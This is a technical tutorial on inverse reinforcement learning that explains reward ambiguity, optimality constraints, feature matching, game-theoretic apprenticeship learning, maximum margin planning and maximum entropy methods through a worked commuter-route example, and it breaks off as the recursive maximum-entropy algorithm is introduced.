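# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Problem Formulations and Algorithms

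## What is observed, what is inferred and what must be assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. The term also refers to the methods for solving this problem, and economists and control engineers study closely related problems under other names.

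### The model of choice

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

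Discounting makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away carries the weight $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of its face value. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the policy can expect from there,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and the Q-value is the same total when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards:

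$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value, where that value itself supposes optimal behaviour later on. This gives the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-values in terms of themselves:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Two further quantities matter more in the inverse problem than in the forward one. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\pi)$ is how often, discounted over time, a policy visits each state-action pair. The policy's expected total reward is $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$, where $R(s,a)$ is the average of $R(s,a,s')$ over next states. This is convenient because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) points out, the occupancy measure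 does not depend on the reward, and the expected total reward is linear in the occupancy measure.

Many methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a)=w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ might include speed and distance to the next car. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of those features, $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\big]$, so the expected return is $J(\pi)=w^\top\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

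### The problem, and a commuter

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) states the problem in the form that most papers use. Given an MDP without its reward function and a set of demonstrations, the goal is to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recorded sequence $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots$ of states and actions. Researchers usually call the person or system that produced the demonstrations the "expert", but "demonstrator" is safer because many of them are not very good at the task. The standard version assumes that the observer sees every state and action without error. Whether the observer also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor varies from method to method.

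That statement depends heavily on what "best explains" means, as a small example shows. A commuter can drive to work by three routes, and an observer has a record of ten trips.

| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Reward | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 1 | $-(2w_1+w_2)$ | 5 |
| Back road | 30 | 0 | $-3w_1$ | 4 |
| Scenic road | 45 | 0 | $-4.5w_1$ | 1 |

Her cost for a trip is $w_1$ times the minutes divided by ten, plus $w_2$ times the number of tolls, and her reward is minus that cost. The two weights are unknown. Their ratio $w_1/w_2$ is the number of tolls she would pay to save ten minutes. The problem is an MDP with one state and three actions, and the episode ends when she arrives, so transitions and discounting have no effect. Over the ten trips, the features average 2.65 (in tens of minutes) and 0.5 (tolls). These averages are the empirical counterpart of feature expectations.

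### Why infer a reward at all

A simpler approach is to copy the ten trips. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy to the recorded state-action pairs with supervised learning, without inferring a reward. Here the policy would choose the motorway 50% of the time, the back road 40% and the scenic road 10%, which may predict next week's trips well. But if the toll doubles or a fourth route opens, these percentages don't show how the choices will change, whereas the reward weights can still be used to make a prediction.

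Arora and Doshi, following an argument of Stuart Russell's, favor learning rewards over policies because a reward describes an agent's preferences compactly and remains useful when the environment changes. They argue that a slight change in transition noise can make a learned policy useless, whereas the reward needs at most an extension to any new states. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, grants that behavioral cloning is simple but finds it fragile because the training data cover few states and the environment may change, and these two problems compound.

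Economists make the same distinction between models that summarise behaviour and models that recover the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has varied it little, so past data provide almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the effects of other taxes. In the simulations, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, increased total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These are a model's predictions, not observed effects of a reform, but a policy learned by copying past behaviour could not have produced them.

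Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem two aims. The scientific aim is to find out what reward a natural system is optimising; lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The practical aim is to build an agent that learns a skill from someone who has it. The aims call for different standards of success. Skalse observes that an imitator can do well with a reward that misstates what the demonstrator wanted, as long as it helps the imitation, but that such a reward is useless to a scientist who wants to know the demonstrator's motive. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledged that their algorithm may never find the expert's reward. They guarantee only that its policy will perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's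 own reward.

### Origins

The problem was studied before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which linear control laws minimise some quadratic cost. This became known in control engineering as inverse optimal control, which is still the preferred term in *An Invitation to Imitation*, an introduction to learning from demonstrations. In 1987 the economist John Rust treated a series of decisions about replacing bus engines as the solution of an MDP and estimated the costs behind them. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning, with models of human and animal behaviour as one use for it. Two years later Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and offered a linear programme for choosing one of them. The economic and machine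 learning traditions developed separately, but Rawat and Rust show how close their mathematics has since become.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Rescaling is another case, since doubling both of the commuter's weights leaves every comparison between routes unchanged.

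Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The additions cancel along a trajectory. Whatever the agent gains through $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state, it gives back through $-\Phi(s')$ one step later, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left over from the start. Every action in a state $s$ therefore has its Q-value shifted by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, and no comparison between actions changes. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies, and also, as Skalse recounts, that no other additive change does so for every possible set of transition probabilities. For the commuter, shaping amounts to a parking fee that is the same whichever way she drives. No number of trips could reveal it. (Her reward, as set up above, has no term for a fixed fee, so in this case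 the choice of features has removed the ambiguity before any data arrive. This happens a good deal in practice, and often without comment.)

When the reward depends on the next state, it is ambiguous in one more way. Suppose an action leads to state $x$ or state $y$ with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either state has the same average as a reward of 2 at $x$ and 0 at $y$, so both produce the same behaviour and demonstrations can't distinguish them. But if the environment changes so that the action always leads to $y$, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 0.

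Skalse characterises this ambiguity exactly for demonstrators who choose noisily according to the softmax rules defined below, with the noise level known. Their behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and this reshuffling over next states. All the rewards that remain rank every policy identically in the environment where the demonstrations were made, so the ambiguity is harmless there, but it is too great to guarantee good results in a new environment. This weakens the argument that rewards transfer better than policies, but does not imply that a recovered reward will usually fail.

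A demonstrator who never errs leaves more uncertainty about the reward than one who makes small, regular errors. Her choices show which action is best in each state but not how much worse the others are, so two rewards can share her optimal policy and still rank the other policies differently. A demonstrator's errors can provide some of this missing information, but only if the observer knows how the demonstrator errs.

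### Preference and mistake

She took the scenic road on one trip. It takes longer than the back road and saves no toll, so if she dislikes driving time at all, it was the wrong choice by the listed features. She may have misread a sign, or she may like the view, which is missing from the list of features, but we can't tell from the record of trips.

The problem extends beyond one odd trip. A commuter who tends to pick low-cost routes under the cost above behaves exactly like one who tends to pick high-cost routes under that cost with its sign reversed. We reject the second description because of what we know about people in general, not because of anything in the ten trips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied algorithms that try to learn both the reward and a model of the demonstrator's errors from a single stream of behaviour. According to Skalse's summary, they proved that degenerate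 solutions always remain, even if the algorithm favours the simplest combination of the two.

IRL therefore requires an assumption about how the demonstrator's choices relate to her reward, and methods differ mainly in this assumption. The simplest is that she chooses optimally. This fits the commuter badly if her reward weights are fixed, because she used three routes in ten trips, and an optimal chooser would vary her route only among those tied for best.

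### Softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation

The usual alternative is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality or, in economics, multinomial logit. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

Every action has a nonzero probability, and higher-value actions are more likely. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent chooses better actions. Between two actions whose values differ by 1, an agent with $\beta=1$ takes the better one 73% of the time and an agent with $\beta=5$ more than 99% of the time; at $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely. Under this rule the zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts uniformly random choice, and data can provide evidence against that. The scale of the reward also changes meaning.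 Since $\beta$ multiplies the reward, behaviour determines only their product, and it is common to set $\beta=1$ and interpret large reward weights as a sign of consistent choice.

Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the chooser makes no mistakes but sees something about each option that the observer does not. If those unseen terms are independent draws from the type I extreme value distribution, which is bell-like but skewed, her optimal choices look like softmax choices to the observer. Rawat and Rust treat this as the standard interpretation in their field. Under this interpretation, the scenic trip was not an error, which matters to anyone who wants to use the weights to judge her welfare.

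When choices follow one another, there is a question about which Q-value belongs in the rule. One option is the optimal $Q^*$, which describes someone who may slip now but evaluates each action as though she will never slip again. The other is to let the later randomness into the values, which leads to the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big],\qquad \alpha=1/\beta.$$

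The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum over next actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp, which is a smooth approximation of the maximum. If two actions each have value 1 and $\alpha=1$, the maximum is 1 and the log-sum-exp is about 1.69. The extra 0.69 is a bonus for having two equally good options, and it vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The equation has a unique solution, and applying softmax to that solution gives the policy that maximises expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the causal entropy, which is the randomness of the policy's choices, each conditioned only on what has happened so far.

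Skalse gives an example of why a bonus for randomness might describe a person. A traveller can take a direct train or a route that is slightly faster if she makes every connection. If she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, she may well take the direct train. The bonus captures some of this caution because it penalises plans that work only if every step goes right. It is still a rough approximation, and Skalse notes that human data differ observably from data generated by the standard rules. The two versions are the same for the commuter, who makes a single choice per trip.

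### The choices a practitioner faces

Someone with a set of demonstrations and a use for the reward has to settle roughly the following, in this order.

- Is it reasonable to treat the demonstrator as optimal or nearly so, and if so, what rule picks one reward from all those that fit?
- If the behaviour is noisy, what model of the noise should take the place of optimality?
- Is a single best reward enough, or does the use call for a probability distribution over rewards?
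- Will hand-written features do, or does the reward need a neural network? Either way, who pays for the inner loop, the planning problem that must be solved again for each candidate reward?
- Would it be cheaper to train the reward and a policy against each other?
- Can the learner act in the environment or a simulator, or is there only a fixed dataset?
- Are the demonstrations good, or are they poor, ranked by quality, or missing their actions?
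- Do they come from one agent doing one task, or from several?
- Can a reward on the current state and action express the task, or does it involve hard constraints or a memory of earlier events?
- If the demonstrator or the learner is a language model, what counts as a state and an action?
- What tests should the recovered reward pass before anyone optimises it, and how have comparable systems done in use?

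## Optimality constraints, feature matching and margins

The earliest IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is optimal or nearly optimal. Many reward functions are consistent with the demonstrations under this assumption, so a method also needs either a rule for choosing one or a way to act well without choosing.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell described that set exactly for an MDP with finitely many states. They assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the transition probabilities, and that the reward depends only on the state. They wrote the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state, and relabeled the actions in each state so that the policy always takes $a_1$. Then $P_{a_1}$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy (rows for the current state, columns for the next), and $P_a$ is the matrix for taking some other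 action $a$.

The policy's values satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which rearranges to $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The inverse exists because $\gamma<1$, and it equals the sum $I+\gamma P_{a_1}+\gamma^2P_{a_1}^2+\dots$. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy.

A policy is optimal when no one-step departure from it pays. The reward $R(s)$ enters every action's Q-value equally, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows line by line. What remains is $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$, and substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

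$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every other action }a.$$

Multiplying the rewards by the inverse gives long-run values, and multiplying those by the difference of matrices compares the expected values of the next states under the two actions. Each row covers one state, so $N$ states and $m$ actions give $N(m-1)$ linear inequalities. The policy is optimal exactly when the reward satisfies all of them.

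The commuter makes one decision per trip, so the inverse has no work to do in her case. Suppose for the moment that she takes the motorway every day. Its cost, $2w_1+w_2$, must be no more than $3w_1$ for the back road and $4.5w_1$ for the scenic road, which gives

$$w_2\le w_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\le 2.5\,w_1.$$

Weights of $(0,0)$ satisfy both. So do $(1,0.5)$, which describes someone who dislikes driving time and tolls, and $(-1,-3)$, which describes someone who enjoys driving and enjoys paying tolls even more.

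### Picking one reward

Requiring the motorway to be strictly best excludes $(0,0)$, but it still admits weights as close to zero as you like. Ng and Russell looked instead for the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from its rivals, and wrote the search as a linear programme:

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_{a\ne a_1}\Big[\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big]-\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1,$$

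subject to the optimality condition and to $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$, where $P_a(s)$ is row $s$ of the matrix. The bracket is the advantage of the policy's action over an alternative, so the minimum is its lead over the second-best action. Without the bound $R_{\max}$, doubling the reward would double the lead for ever. The term $\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$ charges for the total size of the rewards and so favours answers that are zero in most states.

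In the commuter example, let each of the two weights lie between $-1$ and 1. The lead over the second-best route is $w_1-w_2$ whenever $w_1$ is positive. This objective is maximized at $(1,-1)$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and at $(0,0)$ when $\lambda$ is above 1, with no gradual change between them. Under the first solution, she likes a toll as much as she dislikes ten minutes of driving. This happens because she always takes the only road with a toll, so a liking for tolls widens the lead.

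Later methods mostly fix the lead and look for the smallest weights that achieve it. Minimising $w_1^2+w_2^2$ with a lead of at least 1 over both other routes gives $(0.5,-0.5)$, which again implies that she likes tolls. If the observer forbids negative weights, the answer becomes $(1,0)$, which implies that she is indifferent to them. Her behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's assumption about whether weights can be negative.

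Ng and Russell gave two further versions. The first handles large or infinite state spaces by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features. The second handles the case where the observer has only sampled trajectories. It estimates the demonstrator's return from the recorded features, finds weights that favour the demonstrator over a list of other policies, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats.

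Their three experiments were small. In the first, an agent crosses a 5×5 grid from the lower-left to the upper-right corner, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The second is the mountain-car task, which has a continuous state and requires an underpowered car to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The third applies the sampled-trajectory method to a continuous version of the grid. Shaz-5's public reimplementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, reports a reward close to the true one on the 5×5 grid. That grid suits the method because the penalty favours sparse rewards and only the goal square is rewarding.

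### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Some recent work keeps the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, now usually called the feasible set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask what an agent should do in a new environment given only demonstrations. They sort existing answers into three kinds. Best-case methods plan with any reward in the set, which often generalises badly. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible shortfall over the set, which can produce very cautious policies and is generally hard to compute. Average-case methods, which Lazzati and Metelli favour, minimise the expected shortfall over the set.

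A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. An agent can therefore minimise the average shortfall by planning once, using the centroid (mean) of the set as its reward. Lazzati and Metelli derive a closed-form expression for this centroid for an optimal demonstrator and for two kinds of softmax demonstrator, and they give an algorithm that estimates it from a fixed dataset.

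The feasible set is unbounded, so it has to be restricted, and the obvious restriction, a box, is a poor choice because it favours some policies before any behaviour is observed. If the commuter's weights are spread evenly over the square from $-1$ to 1, the scenic road is best for 45% of the square, the motorway for 42.5% and the back road for only 12.5%. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the popular uniform prior over a box has this bias in general, and they replace the box with a set in which all deterministic policies are equally likely.

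Averaging can change predictions even with a simple restriction, such as keeping each weight between 0 and 1. Suppose again that she always takes the motorway. The feasible weights form a triangle with its centroid at $(2/3,1/3)$, so she would pay up to two tolls to save ten minutes. Now an express road opens that takes 15 minutes and charges three tolls. Under the margin answer $(1,0)$ she would switch to it, but under the centroid she would stay on the motorway. Her past choices don't show which prediction is right. The centroid is a sensible choice given this uncertainty, but it adds no evidence about what she wants, and so far it is supported only by theorems and simulations that illustrate them.

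### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice by aiming at performance. Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi$ with the absolute values of its weights summing to at most 1. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$, then

$$\big|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E\big|\;\le\;\lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

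The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The learner does not need to know $w^*$, because the bound holds for every allowed weight vector. If the true reward cannot be fully expressed with the features, performance falls by an amount proportional to the largest error in representing the reward.

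Their projection algorithm searches for such a policy as follows.

1. Choose any policy, compute its feature expectations and call that point $\bar\mu$.
2. Set $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$. Stop if the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Find the optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$ that lies closest to $\mu_E$, and return to step 2.

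The point $\bar\mu$ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies found so far. The learner can achieve it by picking one of those policies at random at the start of each trajectory, with probabilities equal to the weights, and following it to the end. A second version of the algorithm uses quadratic programming in step 2 to find the direction $w$ in which the demonstrator outperforms every policy so far by the widest margin. A support vector machine uses the same calculation to separate two classes of points.

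The target from the commuter's real record is $(2.65, 0.5)$. The algorithm starts with the scenic road at $(4.5, 0)$. The first $w$ is $(-1.85, 0.5)$, for which the motorway is best, and one projection cuts the distance to the target from 1.92 to 0.22. The next $w$ is about $(-0.08, -0.21)$, for which the back road is best, and the distance falls to 0.15. The algorithm continues towards 50% motorway, 40% back road and 10% scenic road. This is the only mixture of the three with her averages, so in her case feature matching reproduces her own percentages.

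The intermediate weights are search directions, not estimates of her preferences. They multiply the features directly, so a negative weight means dislike. The first pair describes someone who likes tolls, and the second describes someone who minds a toll two and a half times as much as ten minutes of driving. The third, about $(-0.14,-0.05)$, describes someone who minds a toll well under half as much as ten minutes of driving.

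Abbeel and Ng proved that with $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, both versions stop within

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations, and that with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is enough to observe

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The number of states appears in neither bound. The constants are pessimistic, though. For 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the second formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations.

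In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. The first test used a 128×128 grid divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried rewards, and moves failed 30% of the time. A handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert. A learner that copied the expert's action in states seen in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere needed many more, and one that fitted a fixed mix of actions to each region never did as well. The test favored IRL because the true reward was exactly linear in the features supplied.

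The driving test had no true reward. One author drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and the learner had 15 features describing the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and a person then picked a policy by inspection. The "nice" driver never crashed and spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The policy learned from that driver had a collision rate of 0.0001 and also spent 60% of the time there. The "nasty" driver, who tried to hit other cars, had a collision rate of 0.117, against 0.133 for the learned policy, but the policy spent less time in the middle lane (32% against 47%). Abbeel and Ng claim only that the algorithm reproduced each style qualitatively, which seems appropriate given that a person selected the policies.

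### Doing better than the demonstrator

A policy that matches a bad driver's features drives badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this ceiling by assuming that the observer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. They set up a zero-sum game. The apprentice picks a mixture of policies $\psi$, and an opponent then picks non-negative weights that sum to 1, so as to make the apprentice look as bad as possible beside the expert:

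$$v^*=\max_\psi\;\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

The value $v^*$ cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same whichever player moves first, and if the weights are chosen first, the apprentice can respond with an optimal policy for them, which does at least as well as the expert. When some mixture beats the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive and the apprentice outperforms the expert whatever the true weights are.

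Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), keeps a weight for each feature. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights. It then shrinks the weights most for features on which that policy does well relative to the expert, so the next round's planning puts more weight on the others. The output is an equal mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for the projection algorithm.

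Syed and Schapire compared the two in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, copying the fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, given the fast demonstrator | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
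| Projection, copying the bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, given the bad demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL with no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical because MWAL drove the same way after watching the bad driver as after watching nobody, so the improvement came from the signs of the features. The fast demonstrator did affect how MWAL drove. If speed were all that mattered, slowing down would have left the apprentice worse off, so it kept the speed and reduced the collisions. An observer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but this forces $v^*$ to zero and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

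Suppose the commuter dislikes both travel time and tolls. The best mixture takes the motorway 42.5% of the time and the back road 57.5%. It averages 25.75 minutes and 0.425 tolls, both lower than her 26.5 minutes and 0.5 tolls, because it drops her trip on the scenic road. If that trip was a mistake, the apprentice has improved on her behaviour, but if she likes the view, it may have made her worse off.

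### Maximum margin planning

In robot navigation, an engineer can draw a good path across one map, but wants a cost function that will produce good paths across maps the robot has not seen. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, treated this as structured prediction, the branch of supervised learning in which the output is a set of linked decisions, here a whole path. They aimed to imitate the demonstrator's behaviour and did not claim that the demonstrator has a reward. They used the MDP to make the predicted decisions consistent with one another.

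Each training example $i$ consists of a map, a demonstrated path $y_i$ and a loss $L_i(y)$ that measures how far any other path $y$ departs from it. A simple loss counts the places that $y$ visits and the demonstrator did not. With $f_i(y)$ for the total features along a path, the method looks for small weights that satisfy

$$w\cdot f_i(y_i)+\zeta_i\;\ge\;\max_y\big[w\cdot f_i(y)+L_i(y)\big].$$

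The demonstrated path must score better than every other path, with a larger margin over paths that differ more from it. The slack $\zeta_i\ge 0$ allows violations but penalizes them. The answer also depends on the loss the observer assigns to each alternative. For a commuter who only ever takes the motorway, a loss of 1 for both other routes gives the earlier answer, $(0.5,-0.5)$. If the observer considers the scenic road a worse error and gives it a loss of 2, the answer becomes $(0.67,-0.33)$.

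A quadratic programme can solve this directly, but it needs a constraint for every state and action on every map. Ratliff and colleagues moved the constraints into the objective instead:

$$c(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\max_y\big[w\cdot f_i(y)+L_i(y)\big]-w\cdot f_i(y_i)\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The maximum inside the sum is an ordinary planning problem with the loss added to the reward, so any fast planner can solve it. This is loss-augmented planning, and it works as a handicap. The planner gets a bonus for straying from the demonstration, and training continues until the demonstrated path wins anyway. If $y_i^*$ is the path the planner returns, the update with step size $\alpha$ is

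$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\big(f_i(y_i^*)-f_i(y_i)\big)+\lambda w\Big].$$

Each update lowers the reward for features that are more common on the planned path and raises it for those more common on the demonstrated path. The objective is convex but has kinks where the best path changes, so the bracketed term is a subgradient, which generalises the gradient to such points. With a small constant step size, the weights quickly approach a neighbourhood of the minimum. With steps that shrink like $1/t$, they converge to the minimum, but more slowly.

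Ratliff and colleagues trained a planner on colour features from a satellite image. After training on a single example path that kept to the road, it followed roads in a separate region. When the example path kept to the trees instead, it planned routes that stayed hidden. In a second experiment, which used laser range data, they also trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. The classifier was right 70–85% of the time, but its paths were poor. This is understandable, since at 80% accuracy with independent errors, a run of ten correct moves happens only about one time in nine. Costs that a trainer set by labelling regions by hand also led to worse paths than the learned costs, even though the trainer had already seen the maps that maximum margin planning produced.

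These costs were linear in the features, so the engineer had to invent features for which a linear cost was adequate. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, relaxed this restriction with boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up simple ones. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, developed the idea into a family of algorithms called LEARCH. Each round plans a path on every map with the loss-augmented costs. It then labels the feature vectors along the planned path $+1$ and those along the demonstrated path $-1$, fits a regressor to these labels by any standard method, and adds the regressor's output to the logarithm of the cost. Exponentiating keeps every cost positive, as planners such as A* require. Ratliff and colleagues used LEARCH for walking robots, grasping and long-distance off-road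 driving.

### When the choices are inconsistent

For all three routes in the commuter's actual record to be optimal, they must tie. This requires $w_1=w_2$ and $w_2=2.5w_1$, and only $(0,0)$ satisfies both. Without the scenic trip, any positive weights with $w_1=w_2$ would satisfy the constraints, so including this one trip out of ten removes all the information from the other nine.

Even with slack, maximum margin planning gives $(0,0)$ for the ten trips when the loss is 1 for any route other than the one she took that day, because the effects of the five motorway trips and the other five on the weights cancel out. If one back-road trip is changed to a motorway trip and the penalty on large weights is light, the answer becomes $(0,-1)$, which describes a woman who enjoys tolls and doesn't care how long she drives. A margin works well when the demonstrations mostly agree and the exceptions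 are small. When someone divides her choices among several options, much of the information is in the proportions, and a method based only on which option should win makes poor use of them.

Feature matching reproduces the proportions, but only by randomising between policies that are each optimal for a different reward. Ratliff and colleagues object that on real problems a single optimal policy almost never matches the demonstrator's feature counts, while infinitely many mixtures of policies do, and some of these mixtures behave very differently from others. They credit maximum entropy methods with resolving this by using a probabilistic model that selects one stochastic policy.

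## Maximum entropy methods for noisy behaviour

Feature matching requires a policy whose average features equal the demonstrator's, and usually many policies qualify. If we ignore tolls and require only that the commuter's predicted trips average 26.5 minutes, a mixture of 74% motorway and 26% scenic road qualifies, and so does a mixture of 35% motorway and 65% back road. Each mixture excludes a road she used, although the 26.5-minute average gives no reason to exclude it.

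In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is $-\sum p\log p$. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The rule, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, therefore spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. For the 26.5-minute condition, it gives probabilities of about 55% for the motorway, 31% for the back road and 13% for the scenic road.

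### From entropy to likelihood

Write $f(\tau)$ for the total features along a trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ for their average over the demonstrations. When actions have certain results, the problem is

$$\max_p\;-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)=\tilde f,\qquad\sum_\tau p(\tau)=1.$$

Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the feature constraints and $\nu$ to the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau)-1+\theta\cdot f(\tau)+\nu=0$, and therefore

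$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers work as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. For a single decision this is the softmax choice rule with $\beta=1$.

To find $\theta$, consider the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under this distribution, $L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. Its gradient is

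$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(\tau)],$$

the observed features minus the expected ones. The gradient is zero exactly when the features match, so maximising entropy under the matching constraint and maximising likelihood within the exponential family are the same problem (each is the dual of the other). $L$ is concave, so a gradient method can't get stuck on a false peak. The fitted distribution also inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee: if the true reward is linear in the features, it earns what the demonstrator earned.

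A road network has far too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm sums over them recursively.

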